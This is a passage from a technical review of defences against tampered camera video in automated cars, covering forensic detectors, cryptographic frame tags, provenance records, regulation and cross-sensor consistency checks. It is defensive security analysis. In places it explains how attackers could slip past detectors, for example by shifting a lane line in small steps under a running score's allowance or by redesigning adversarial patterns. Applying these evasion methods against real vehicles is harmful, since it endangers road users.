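A program can reach an F1 of 0.67 by calling every frame manipulated, because half of the frames were manipulated, so its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1. Hasan and colleagues found that DeCLIP and PSCC-Net labelled most frames as manipulated. Choosing the threshold by F1 encourages this when the scores contain little useful information. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, shows that none of the programs could reliably distinguish manipulated frames from unmanipulated ones.

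This is a weak test of what forensic software could do, because the programs analysed each frame separately and nobody had trained them on this kind of edit. The attack covers a pedestrian with real pixels from the same camera and the same part of the picture, so a single frame may contain few traces of the edit. Hasan and colleagues expect that a program trained on such edits might do better.

Comparing frames over time might also help. Random sensor noise differs from frame to frame in raw video, so an exact repeat of an earlier block of pixels would be suspicious. But video compression also copies unchanged blocks, and an attacker could add fresh noise to the patch. Hasan and colleagues did not test this approach. They also point out that detecting the edit does not restore the pedestrian to the image. The car's software could flag the video as altered, but that would not reveal that someone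 was on the road.

### Finding cuts and edited areas in a recording

An investigator with a stored recording has more time and can examine the frames before and after a suspected edit. In *Temporal Tampering Detection in Automotive Dashcam Videos Using Frame Difference Features*, Shinwari, Khairuddin and Haniff (2025) searched dashcam recordings for deleted, inserted and duplicated frames. For each pair of consecutive frames, their program counts the pixels whose brightness changes by at least 30 levels out of 255. They then use a small neural network to look for unusual spikes in the series of counts.

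The researchers cut recordings from the D2-City dataset into ten-second clips and altered 13 frames in each, about half a second of video. The program correctly classified 98.9% of clips in the insertion test, 94.4% in the deletion test and 92.4% in the duplication test. Inserted frames were probably the easiest to find because they came from other videos, so the whole scene changed. In the deletion test, the program missed 6 of 171 altered clips and wrongly flagged 13 of 171 untouched ones.

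The program did much worse on BDD-A, another set of driving videos. Its accuracy for deleted frames fell to 63.6%, where guessing would give 50%. It found only 52% of the deletions, and the published figures imply that it flagged about a quarter of the untouched clips. The method also depends on a visible jump, so it would probably miss frames deleted while the car was stopped at a red light.

Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, tried to make this kind of check adapt to the scene. They took 100 genuine videos, generated a short fake continuation from the hundredth frame of each, and then let the original video resume. An image model turned each frame into a list of numbers describing its content. The program measured the distance d between consecutive descriptions and compared it with the average μ and the typical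 variation σ in nearby frames:

Z = (d − μ) / σ

If d is usually about 0.02 and varies by 0.005, a distance of 0.05 gives a Z of 6 and stands out. In a busier scene where d is usually 0.05, the same distance gives a Z of 0. The program needed no training and passed 95% of the untouched videos. Umur and colleagues still conclude that the thresholds need to adapt better to the content. Their videos showed indoor and nature scenes, and a lorry passing close to a dashcam might also make d jump.

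Smoothly painting a pedestrian out of every frame may cause no visible jump between frames. *VICA* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for edited areas instead. The system hides parts of a 16-frame clip, and a video model predicts them from the rest. A trained network then examines the differences between the prediction and the actual video. Prediction errors alone do not prove an edit, since the model also makes mistakes on genuine video.

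VICA scored 72.7% on a set of videos made with eight editing methods, six of which it had not seen in training. The score measures the overlap between the area a program marks as edited and the area that was actually edited (shared area divided by combined area). Two older programs, ViLocal and TruVIL, scored 12.3% and 14.8%. The tests used general video rather than road video.

VICA wrongly marked 0.39% of the regions in genuine videos as tampered with, an average of 18 of the 4,608 regions in each clip. Lin and colleagues found these errors mostly in plain backgrounds such as sky and water, and road video contains a lot of sky. VICA also crops each picture to its centre and shrinks it to 384 by 384 pixels. Cropping a 1920 by 1080 picture to a square would discard 44% of its width, including the edges where pedestrians often appear. A pedestrian 45 pixels tall would shrink to 16 pixels,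 the height of a single region.

### Recognising generated street video

Some false recordings contain almost no original frames. For example, the videos Liu and colleagues made to show a pedestrian on a collision course keep only the first frame of the real drive. In such cases, a defender may do better to check whether a computer generated the whole video.

*Detection of GAN-synthesized street videos* (Alamayreh and Barni, 2021) suggests that synthetic street video is easy to detect under controlled conditions. The study generated 600 videos with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to recognise them as fake. The detector judged one frame at a time and was almost always right when the training and test videos came from the same source. Strong compression lowered its accuracy only to about 95%, even when it had been trained on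 uncompressed video.

Changing the source of the videos reduced accuracy far more. A detector trained on fakes based on the KITTI recordings was right only 50% of the time on fakes based on Cityscapes, another set of German street videos, which is no better than guessing. Some other combinations of training and test sources gave accuracies of 88% and 99%. The detector may have partly learned the look of a particular dataset.

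Newer detectors work better on videos from unfamiliar generators. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al., 2026) reports on a competition in which 12 teams submitted detectors without seeing any of the test videos, which came from 13 video generators and 21 sources of real video. The best team reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for an older detector. On videos from Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, which generates driving scenes, the top five teams scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

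Genuine dashcam footage was the hardest kind of real video to tell from the fakes, with an average AUC of 0.78. The top five teams' scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. The team with 0.49 had the second-best overall score, so a detector that works well on general video can do no better than chance on dashcam footage. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that the dashcam clips differed from the rest in content and technical traces. For instance, the dashcam clips had only 10 frames a second, while most other real videos had 25 to 30.

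Ordinary processing also weakened the detectors. Average AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.77 and 0.79 after the organisers compressed the videos again, and to 0.62 when they filmed the videos from a screen. An insurer who receives a dashcam clip through a messaging app may therefore find tampering harder to detect than one who takes the file from the camera. None of the detectors worked well at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

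### How often would a car raise a false alarm?

At 20 frames a second, a detector checks 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine frames, it raises 72 false alarms an hour. To raise one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, it could wrongly flag only about one in 72 million frames.

Attacks are rare, so almost every alarm is false. Suppose one attack occurs in 10,000 hours of driving, recorded at 20 frames per second, and lasts 100 frames. A detector that catches 99% of tampered frames and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones would raise 99 correct alarms and about 720,000 false ones. About one alarm in 7,000 would be correct. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem because the share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the detector is.

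A car can reduce false alarms by responding only when the detector flags several frames in a row. Waiting for three frames takes only 0.15 seconds. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of frames and its errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms would begin about once in 14,000 hours. But real errors tend to cluster, because driving out of a tunnel or through heavy spray can disturb many consecutive frames, so such runs would probably be much more frequent.

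The random-width defence may suffer less from this problem, because it compares each frame with a known number rather than judging whether the scene looks normal. Lost packets and late commands could still cause false alarms, and Peri and Wool give no false-alarm rate for this defence.

With stored recordings, a person can review each alarm, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 dashcam clips, ten of which have missing frames. At the error rates Shinwari and colleagues measured on D2-City, their program would flag nearly all of the altered clips and about 75 genuine ones, so only about one flagged clip in nine would have been altered.

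## What can cryptographic signatures and provenance records prove?

If a camera has a secret key, the driving computer can detect tampering more reliably than by examining the picture. The camera uses the key to calculate a message authentication code, or tag, from each frame, and the computer checks the tag when the frame arrives. A correct tag shows that nobody has changed the frame since the camera tagged it, although the camera may have filmed a fake sign.

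### Checking three frames

The camera and the computer first need a shared key that nobody else knows. Each can prove its identity with a certificate, a file the manufacturer signs to vouch for the part, or with a secret that the factory stored in both parts. They then agree on a new key K for the session.

For each frame, the camera raises a counter by one and calculates

tag = MAC(K, counter, frame)

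It sends the frame, the counter and the tag. The computer repeats the calculation with its own copy of K. It accepts the frame only if the two tags match and the counter is higher than the last one it accepted.

Suppose the camera sends frames 41, 42 and 43, and an attacker on the cable interferes with the last two.

| What arrives | Tag | Counter | Computer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 41, unaltered | Matches | 41, higher than 40 | Accept |
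| Frame 42 with a stop sign pasted in | Does not match | 42, higher than 41 | Reject |
| Frame 41 again, in place of frame 43 | Matches | 41, not higher than 41 | Reject |

The attacker could renumber the old frame as 43, but the tag also covers the counter, so the old tag would no longer match. Without K, the attacker can only guess a new tag, and a guess at a 32-bit tag has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. At 20 frames a second, it would take about seven years on average to get one false frame accepted.

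An ordinary checksum doesn't stop an attacker from altering frames or replaying old ones, because anyone can compute it without a key. If a camera sends the sum of a frame's brightness values as a checksum, an attacker who pastes in a stop sign can send the new sum. An unprotected frame counter doesn't prevent replay either, because the attacker can write the next number on an old frame.

Checksums and frame counters are useful for detecting accidental errors. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Service Extensions*, a description of a standard for image sensors, lists a cyclic redundancy check and a frame counter as safety features for detecting transmission errors and lost or duplicated frames. The standard provides cryptographic protection separately. A camera advertised with only a checksum and a frame counter may therefore have no protection against an attacker.

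### Genuine frames that arrive late

A counter shows the order of the frames but not their age, so it does not reveal an attack that delays every frame by 0.3 seconds. To detect the delay, the computer needs the time at which the camera captured each frame.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a lane-following system that uses digital signatures to check its camera images. The sensor signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one. When the system starts, the sensor sends its public key to a separate safety monitor over a one-time connection. It then adds a timestamp to each image, signs both and sends them to the controller that looks for lane lines. The monitor checks that the signature is valid and that the timestamp is newer than all previous ones and less than 0.8 seconds old. A hacked controller therefore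 cannot pass off an altered or old image as a current one.

The 0.8-second time limit is long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 11 metres, and the attacker's 0.3-second delay would pass the check. A shorter limit would catch more attacks but also reject genuine frames delayed by ordinary network traffic. The experiment used stored dashcam images instead of a live camera, and the sensor and monitor shared one computer's clock. In a real car they might have separate clocks, which an attacker could falsify, as in the DejaVu attack.

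### The MIPI Camera Security Framework

The most detailed public standard for authenticating car cameras is a security framework for CSI-2, the interface that image sensors in cars usually use to send data. The MIPI Alliance (2024), the industry group behind CSI-2, released the framework in October 2024 and developed it with companies including Bosch, Mobileye, NVIDIA, Sony and onsemi. Until then, companies had to rely on proprietary security, according to the group's chair.

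MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes a process that starts with component authentication, in which the computer checks that it is connected to a legitimate sensor. This guards against someone replacing the camera with a device that sends false video. The components use certificates or a pre-shared key for this check, then set up session keys. The sensor tags its data with a shared-key method, which is faster because it takes less computing than public-key signatures.

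A manufacturer can have the sensor send a tag for each frame or for smaller units of data. With one tag per frame, the computer must receive the whole frame before it can complete the check. More frequent tags reveal a change sooner but create more work. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026), an article from the chip-design company Synopsys, lists replay among the attacks that the framework's algorithms can prevent.

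Encryption is optional because the tag exposes changes even if anyone can view the video. Encrypting the video stops outsiders from viewing the pictures, which may reveal where the car has been.

The last of the four original specifications protects commands to the camera. MIPI expected to complete it by the end of 2024 but released it in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. Without this protection, an attacker could tell a genuine camera to overexpose its pictures, and the camera would put a correct tag on each useless frame. Attacks by PlaxidityX and by Peri and Wool used a camera's own stop command, but their cameras took commands over Ethernet, while the new specification covers a different control connection, based on the I2C standard.

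Setting up a secure session also delays the first picture, which is a nuisance for a driver who wants to reverse out of a parking space. MIPI planned a faster option for 2026 that would halve the number of set-up steps.

### What does partial protection leave exposed?

At 20 frames a second and one byte per pixel, the camera in Peri and Wool's test car produces

1936 × 1216 × 20 = 47,083,520 bytes per second

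or about 47 megabytes. A modern computer can tag data much faster than this. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (2026) measured up to 7.4 gigabytes a second for GMAC, the method MIPI recommends for fast sensors. That is about 157 times the load of this camera. The test concerned mobile-phone networks, however, and a sensor chip has far less power and cooling than a general-purpose computer.

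Newer sensors also produce much more data. The Sony IMX828 delivers up to 45 frames a second at about 8.3 million pixels each. At one byte per pixel, this comes to 375 megabytes a second, and high-dynamic-range pictures usually need more than one byte per pixel. A 16-byte tag adds less than 0.001% to the size of one of Peri and Wool's frames. Most of the added work is computing the tag from every byte of the picture.

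MIPI therefore lets manufacturers save effort by protecting only part of each frame, or none of it, and change the level of protection from one frame to the next. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* calls this a "sliding scale". With partial protection, an attacker can change the unprotected data without affecting the tag.

How much this matters depends on which parts the tag covers. If the tag always left out the same 135 neighbouring rows, Peri and Wool's stop sign would fit into the gap. If the camera instead included each row with a probability of one in ten, chosen at random and hidden from the attacker, a change to 135 rows would escape with a probability of

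0.9¹³⁵ ≈ 1 in 1.5 million

The random version would give strong protection for about a tenth of the work. It is only an illustration, because MIPI shares the full specifications only with its members, so outsiders cannot check what options manufacturers have. The public descriptions suggest that manufacturers choose based on the importance of the data and the structure of the frame, and an attacker might be able to predict those choices.

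The computer also has to reject frames that lack the agreed level of protection. If it accepts untagged frames whenever the stream is marked as unprotected, an attacker may be able to remove the tags and change the marking.

### Do any cars use it?

Sensors with these features exist, but there seems to be no public confirmation that any production car has MIPI's frame authentication switched on.

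onsemi (2023) reports that it began adding cybersecurity features to selected driver-assistance sensors in 2018, well before MIPI's framework. OMNIVISION (2025) announced an 8-megapixel sensor, the OX08D20, that supports the MIPI standard for protecting image data. It planned samples for November 2025 and mass production for the last quarter of 2026. Cars designed around this sensor will therefore take some time to reach the road.

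An older OMNIVISION sensor, the OX08D10, may have reached cars sooner. According to Semiconductor Digest, it already complied with the same standard and was due to enter mass production in the second half of 2024. But OMNIVISION's announcement of the newer sensor lists support for the standard as an upgrade over the OX08D10, which seems to conflict with that report. Design World's *HDR image sensors integrate with autonomous platforms* reports that NVIDIA's Hyperion platform for autonomous vehicles supports the OX08D10, so its use in cars is plausible, but a carmaker can install a sensor without using its security features.

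Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) lists camera verification, detection of altered images and authenticated communication as options for its IMX828 image sensor, and does not mention the MIPI security standard. Synopsys sells designs that let chipmakers build the MIPI checks into the processors that receive the camera data.

Some cars may already authenticate their camera data with methods that their makers keep confidential. But not all do, since no authentication tag prevented Yeo and colleagues from altering the video on their BMW test bench.

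### Protecting the network instead

A carmaker can also protect the connection that carries the video with MACsec, which secures each Ethernet link between two neighbouring devices separately. In the automotive version described in *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), the factory gives each link its own long-term key, from which the devices derive short-lived keys. This would stop an attacker from changing the video by connecting a device to the cable.

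MACsec would not stop an attacker who controls a computer along the route, because each device removes the protection when a frame arrives and adds new protection before passing it on. An attacker who took over BMW's body domain controller, for example, could alter the picture and send it to the screen under valid MACsec protection.

IPsec and TLS can protect data travelling between two computers, even if the devices along the way are untrustworthy. Peri and Wool consider both a more complete defence than their own, but significantly more complex. *Automatic Intent-Based Secure Service Creation Through a Multilayer SDN Network Orchestration* (2018), a paper on telecommunications networks, also criticises IPsec for its complexity, added delay and larger packets.

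The delay need not be a serious problem. In *Assessing the Latency of Network Layer Security in 5G Networks* (2025), IPsec added an average of 55 microseconds to a round trip. A car at 50 km/h moves less than a millimetre in that time. Even if the full delay applied separately to each of the 265 packets in one of Peri and Wool's frames, it would take up about 15 of the 50 milliseconds between frames. The actual total should be lower, because a computer can process one packet while another is still travelling. However, the measurement comes from a mobile network, and a slower processor in a car could give a different result.

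| Protection | Where it starts and ends | Where an attacker could still change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| MIPI framework | Sensor chip to main processor | Before the sensor tags it, or after the processor checks it |
| MACsec | One device to its neighbour | In any device that forwards the video |
| IPsec or TLS | One computer to another | Between the sensor chip and the computer that starts the connection |

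Radio attacks corrupt data between the image sensor and the processor, so detecting them depends on where protection begins. If the sensor chip has already tagged the frame, the coloured strips caused by the attack will make the tag check fail. If a separate device in the camera adds IPsec protection further along the route, it may protect the damaged picture as if it were genuine.

Another problem arises when one camera sends its video to several computers at once. Cena, Seno and Scanzio (2025), in *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios*, point out that MACsec does not prove which device sent such a message. All members of the group share a key, so a hacked display computer could pose as the camera. Cena and colleagues consider public-key signatures too demanding for small computers that have to react in real time, so they propose methods based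 on TESLA, a protocol unrelated to the carmaker. In TESLA, the sender tags a message using a secret key and reveals the key later. The receiver cannot check the message until the key arrives, which could delay the car's response to a pedestrian.

### What a correct tag cannot show

A camera will add the same kind of authentication tag to an image of a fake stop sign as to an image of a real one, so attacks that use signs, stickers or projected images would pass the authentication check.

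The tag's protection also ends before the driving software uses the picture, because the image signal processor changes the data that the tag covers. The computer must check the tag before this processing and then rely on its own software to keep the picture intact. Zhou and colleagues' attack on OpenPilot changed the frame in the computer's memory after it had arrived, so a tag from the camera would not have exposed the change.

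An attacker who steals the key can make correct tags for any picture. With shared-key tags, the attacker can steal it from either the camera or the driving computer, because both need the same key. A security chip can make the key hard to copy, but malicious software with access to the chip may be able to make it tag false pictures without reading the key. If every car of a model had the same key, an attacker could buy one car, extract the key and use it against all the others.

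An attacker who corrupts every tag can leave the car without usable video, forcing it to slow down, stop or rely on other sensors.

### Provenance records for stored video

The shared-key tag that protects a live stream is poor evidence in court. Anyone with the key to check a tag can also create one, so a carmaker accused of editing a crash video could not use the tag to prove its innocence. A public-key signature solves this problem because an investigator can check it without being able to forge it.

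A provenance record uses such signatures to document which device made a file and how people later edited it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) describes it as an opt-in system for recording the history of images, video, audio and other files. According to an early version of the specification, the record consists of statements about things such as the capture device, the edits and the link to the file's content. Software bundles these statements into a claim and signs it.

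A provenance record typically identifies its video by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Suppose a dashcam signs a clip and the owner later trims the clip with compatible software. The software can add a signed entry that describes the trim and includes a hash of the new file. If someone then paints out a pedestrian with an ordinary editing program, the file no longer matches the recorded hash, and an insurer who checks the record will see the mismatch.

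But the editor could also delete the record. The insurer would then have a clip without provenance, like almost every genuine dashcam clip today. As long as the system is voluntary and rare, a missing record is hardly suspicious. Someone could also get a valid record for an edited video by playing it on a good screen and filming it with a camera that signs its recordings.

C2PA is also unsuitable for stopping a live attack, because it helps people inspect a file afterwards, whereas a driving computer has to decide within milliseconds whether a frame is unaltered and current.

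No one appears to have announced a vehicle camera or dashcam with C2PA support. The closest comparison is in building security. ONVIF (2025), an industry group for networked security products, has a specification for surveillance cameras in which each camera signs its video with its own key at the moment of capture. The signatures are part of the video, so an investigator can check whether anyone modified the frames after capture. ONVIF presents this as a complement to C2PA.

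A similar system could work in cars and would be particularly useful for the images that automated vehicles are to store around a crash. It would have to sign the order and number of the frames as well as their content. Otherwise, someone could cut out the two seconds before an impact and leave only frames with valid signatures.

### Do the rules require authenticated cameras?

UN Regulation 155 does not explicitly require carmakers to authenticate camera data. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

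To get a vehicle type approved under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system. It must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test that protection. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider and measures against them. The manufacturer must apply the listed measures that are relevant to its risks, or use another suitable measure if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient.

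Several entries could apply to cameras, although the regulation never mentions cameras by name.

| Threat in the annex | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Man-in-the-middle and replay attacks on communication channels | The vehicle shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives |
| Malicious messages inside the vehicle | The manufacturer should consider measures to detect them |
| Unauthorised hardware added to the vehicle | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access |
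| Theft of cryptographic keys | Security controls for storing keys |

The first entry comes closest to requiring authenticated video. If a manufacturer finds in its risk assessment that someone could alter the video on its way to the driving computer, it has to verify the data or show that another measure is adequate. But many of the examples in this part of the annex concern messages from outside the car, and the entry on internal messages is much weaker. A manufacturer could argue that a dedicated camera cable and a well-protected gateway reduce the risk enough.

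Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024) read the regulation more strictly in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements*. They conclude that it creates a need for authenticated components, integrity checks and protection all the way from the sensor chip to the computer. These are recommendations by the MIPI Alliance, whose security working group they co-chair and whose framework offers these same features.

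Carmakers and engineers have argued about how far the annex dictates technical solutions. In *UN R155* (2023), the engineering association SAE International objected to the annex's example of false satellite-navigation signals. It agreed that cryptographic authentication might be a good answer, but did not want the regulation to imply that the technology was needed before it was widely used. The 2025 text still contains the example.

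Manufacturers commonly use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to meet the regulation. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* states that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to the standard. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to identify, rate and manage risks throughout a vehicle's life, but does not prescribe particular technologies. For example, Sony follows it in developing the IMX828 sensor, but sells the sensor's authentication features as an option.

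## How far do other sensors expose a false picture?

When an attacker erases a pedestrian from the camera picture, the car's LiDAR still receives reflections from that person. Software can detect the conflict by comparing the two sensors' data, without needing a secret key or traces of editing. Testing whether two sources of information about a scene agree is called a consistency check. Its value depends on what the second source can measure and whether the attacker can alter that source too.

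### Projecting LiDAR points into the picture

A LiDAR produces points in three dimensions, so the software first has to calculate where each point should appear in the flat picture. If a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, its pixel coordinates are

u = f × X / Z + c₁ and v = f × Y / Z + c₂

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the picture.

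Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, f is 1,000 and the centre is at (968, 608). A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall stands 20 metres ahead and one metre to the right. The formula places the feet at (1018, 683) and the top of the head at (1018, 598), so the pedestrian's LiDAR points should fall in a strip 85 pixels tall. If the camera's detector finds nobody there, the camera and LiDAR results conflict.

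The car cannot raise an alarm for every unexplained point, because spray, exhaust and leaves also reflect laser light, and detectors miss real objects even without an attack. Engineers therefore set a threshold, such as a minimum number of neighbouring points. If the LiDAR measures every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, about 87 points land on a pedestrian half a metre wide at 20 metres, but only about 22 at 40 metres. The distances in the table follow from this example, and the false-alarm rates are illustrative assumptions.

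| Points needed for an alarm | Farthest erased pedestrian detected | False alarms per hour (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 metres | 30 |
| 20 | 42 metres | 3 |
| 50 | 26 metres | 0.2 |

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 64 metres from 100 km/h. The highest threshold would leave it about 0.7 seconds to decide at 50 km/h, but only the lowest would give enough warning at 100 km/h.

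A pedestrian pasted into the video causes the opposite conflict. The laser pulses pass through the spot where the person appears to stand and reflect off the road or a wall behind it, which is good evidence that nobody is there. If no pulse comes back, the evidence is weaker, because rain or a dark surface can also reduce the reflection.

### Why can't LiDAR check a red light?

If an attacker turns a green traffic light red in the camera image, the LiDAR data will still confirm that there is a traffic light in the right place. But LiDAR measures reflections of its own laser, so it cannot detect which lamp is lit, and neither can radar.

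A map can show where traffic lights and signs should be, but not the current colour of a light. It could contradict the stop sign that Peri and Wool pasted into the corner of a road scene, but it would also contradict a genuine stop sign that road workers had put up that morning.

A second camera can check a traffic light's colour if the attacker cannot alter that camera's picture too. The light could also send its state by radio, but the car would then depend on roadside equipment, which Hasan and colleagues assume their attacker has broken into.

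### PhyScout compares sensor reports with points in the picture

People notice at once when an obstacle vanishes or jumps to another place, and *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes software meant to give a car the same ability. The software finds distinctive points in each frame, such as corners and edges, and calculates their 3D positions from how they shift as the car moves. It then predicts where the points should appear in the next frame and measures how far off the predictions are on average.

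The software uses these points to check what the other sensors and the perception system report. If the perception system reports an obstacle close ahead, but the points in that part of the picture belong to a distant kerb, the error rises sharply. If the detector stops reporting a car whose points still appear where they should, the software flags the car as hidden. It also raises an alarm if the detector suddenly relabels a car as a bird while the car's points stay the same.

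Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout in the CARLA simulator by changing position and obstacle data inside the driving system Apollo. PhyScout detected each kind of attack in 55 to 75 milliseconds. The false data took 208 milliseconds to affect Apollo's control commands, so there was time to block the resulting action. In a trial with a small robot, PhyScout flagged every manipulated stop sign and no ordinary ones. But the robot moved indoors at one metre a second, and the trial covered only one kind of attack.

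The method is less suited to an edited camera stream because it treats the camera as the trusted reference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, and they exclude attacks through the car's internal network. An attacker who paints road over a pedestrian in the video also removes the pedestrian's points, so the rule for hidden obstacles cannot detect the pedestrian.

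In one recorded scene, the researchers had to move more than 62% of the points before PhyScout's overall error was affected. A small patch therefore cannot easily confuse the system, but for the same reason a small edit may not show up in that error. Replayed footage should be easier to detect, because the whole picture would stop matching the car's movement.

### Does the object move like what it appears to be?

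*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which uses differences in how objects typically move to find those with the wrong label. For example, a pedestrian does not normally travel at 50 km/h. A neural network predicts what an object is from only the position, shape and movement of the boxes that the tracker has drawn around it over time. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

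PercepGuard wrongly flagged at most 5% of genuine objects in BDD100K driving video and detected up to 99% of attacks by people who did not know about it. Detection fell to 85.6% when attackers who did know also changed the shape of the boxes, for example by making a car's wide box tall and narrow like a person's. Man and colleagues raised it to 99% in simulated driving by also giving the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. In real-world tests with a screen or projector on a moving vehicle, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks.

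A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a busy street, where a car tracking 20 real objects would wrongly flag one on average. PercepGuard also cannot detect an erased pedestrian, because no label or boxes remain for it to compare.

Man and colleagues leave out digital changes to the camera data, arguing that an attacker with that much access could change the perception system's results directly. That is true of an attacker who controls the driving computer, but a device on the camera cable can change only the picture, not the results directly.

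*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on drones that follow a person by camera, gave a much less favourable picture of how the check performs against attackers who know about it. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flew closer to keep the person the same size in the picture. They then redesigned the pattern so that the boxes stayed consistent with a walking person.

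| Check | What it examines | Alarms, first pattern | Alarms, redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Whether the boxes move like a pedestrian's | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | Whether detector and tracker agree, and whether the body's pose is plausible | 88.8% | 52.4% |

A plain umbrella set off VOGUES in 66.3% of cases, which makes the 52.4% less reassuring. A third check, VisionGuard, looks for unexpected changes in the drone's movement. It missed the attack at every setting that Xie and colleagues tried, including those that caused false alarms in ordinary flight.

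These results show that a check can lose most of its value when the attacker controls both things it compares. They don't show that the stronger version of PercepGuard, which also uses the vehicle's speed, would fail in a car, because Xie and colleagues tested the version that uses only the boxes, on drones that followed a single person.

Checks that look for flicker are also less useful against stable attacks. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), infrared light on a traffic sign produced the intended wrong label in all but one of 163 frames, so the paper predicts that checks over time will have a limited effect. However, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *PhySense* that their consistency reasoning resists attackers who adapt to it, so the weakness may not affect every such check equally.

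A comparison of an object's appearance with its movement can be harder to manipulate when an independent sensor measures the movement. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies PercepGuard's idea to defending ports against disguised drone boats. A camera identifies the type of boat, and radar measures its movement. To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to make the boat itself move like the type it resembles.

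In Reifschneider's simulated attacks by boats disguised as recreational craft, a check on how fast the boat was closing in flagged 94% to 95% of direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Together, the two checks wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless boats. An attacker who stayed below both limits escaped detection but needed at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. The simulations used recorded ship positions in place of radar data, and road traffic moves very differently. The principle should still carry over, because relabelling a lorry as a pedestrian in the video does not change the speed that radar measures.

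### Does the picture fit the car's own movement?

When a car steers left, the lane lines in its camera picture should shift to the right. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) compare such predictions with sensor measurements. They used a model car that followed a line on the ground by camera. Their software used the car's speed and steering angle to predict its distance from the line, then calculated the residual r, the difference between the measured and predicted distances.

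A single large residual may be noise, so the software keeps a running score S:

new S = S + |r| − b, or 0 if the result is negative

It subtracts the allowance b at each step so that ordinary errors do not build up, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Suppose b is 0.05 metres and the threshold is 0.3 metres. Errors of 0.03 metres leave S at zero, but a jump of 0.5 metres raises S to 0.45 and triggers the alarm.

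In the test, a malicious program sent a false image to the driving software more often than the camera sent real ones. The line appeared to jump by half a metre, and the car steered away from the real one. SAVIOR detected the attack after 0.1 seconds.

An attacker who knows the allowance can keep S from rising by moving the line only 0.05 metres more than predicted at each step. If each new prediction starts from the last false position, ten steps move the line by half a metre. A smaller allowance slows the attacker but causes more false alarms.

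Quinonez and colleagues tested such patient attackers on a drone's gyroscope, GPS and altitude readings, but not on the car's camera. When the drone used an older detector, false altitude readings crashed it without triggering an alarm. SAVIOR did not detect the attacker either, but it limited the attacker to a small deviation, and the drone recovered when the attack ended.

Comparing the picture with the car's measured motion can help detect attacks that change the whole view. In the replay test by Zhou and colleagues, the car drifted out of its lane while the recorded picture did not respond to its steering. If a gyroscope measures a turn of 10 degrees a second and the picture shows no turn for half a second, distant objects are about 87 pixels out of place at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Erasing a pedestrian causes no such error, because the rest of the scene still moves correctly.

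### Does a car brake when only one sensor detects something?

Peri and Wool's claim that sensor fusion would not stop their attack depends on their assumption that a car brakes when a single sensor detects something with high confidence. The best-known support for this assumption is Nassi and colleagues' *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). Xu and colleagues report that Nassi's team made Tesla's Autopilot brake by projecting a pedestrian onto the road.

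Tesla still fitted its cars with a forward radar at the time, so the camera's detection probably did not need confirmation from radar. But this evidence covers only one driver assistance system from 2020. Radar of that period was poor at detecting people standing still, so engineers had reason not to treat a missing radar signal as proof of an empty road. A LiDAR that measures the bare road surface behind the phantom would give much stronger evidence that the phantom is not a real object.

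Whether a car should require its sensors to agree depends on which mistake its designers fear more. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each independently miss 1% of pedestrians.

| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | To add a false pedestrian, attacker must fool | To hide a real one, attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | One sensor | Both |
| Both must agree | 1.99% | Both | One sensor |

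Peri and Wool's claim is therefore plausible for added objects, but the same cautious rule, which lets one sensor trigger the brakes, protects against erased ones. A car that required its sensors to agree would ignore the phantom but also miss about one real pedestrian in 50. Chen and colleagues' simulations show the benefit of the cautious rule, because emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by a false distance.

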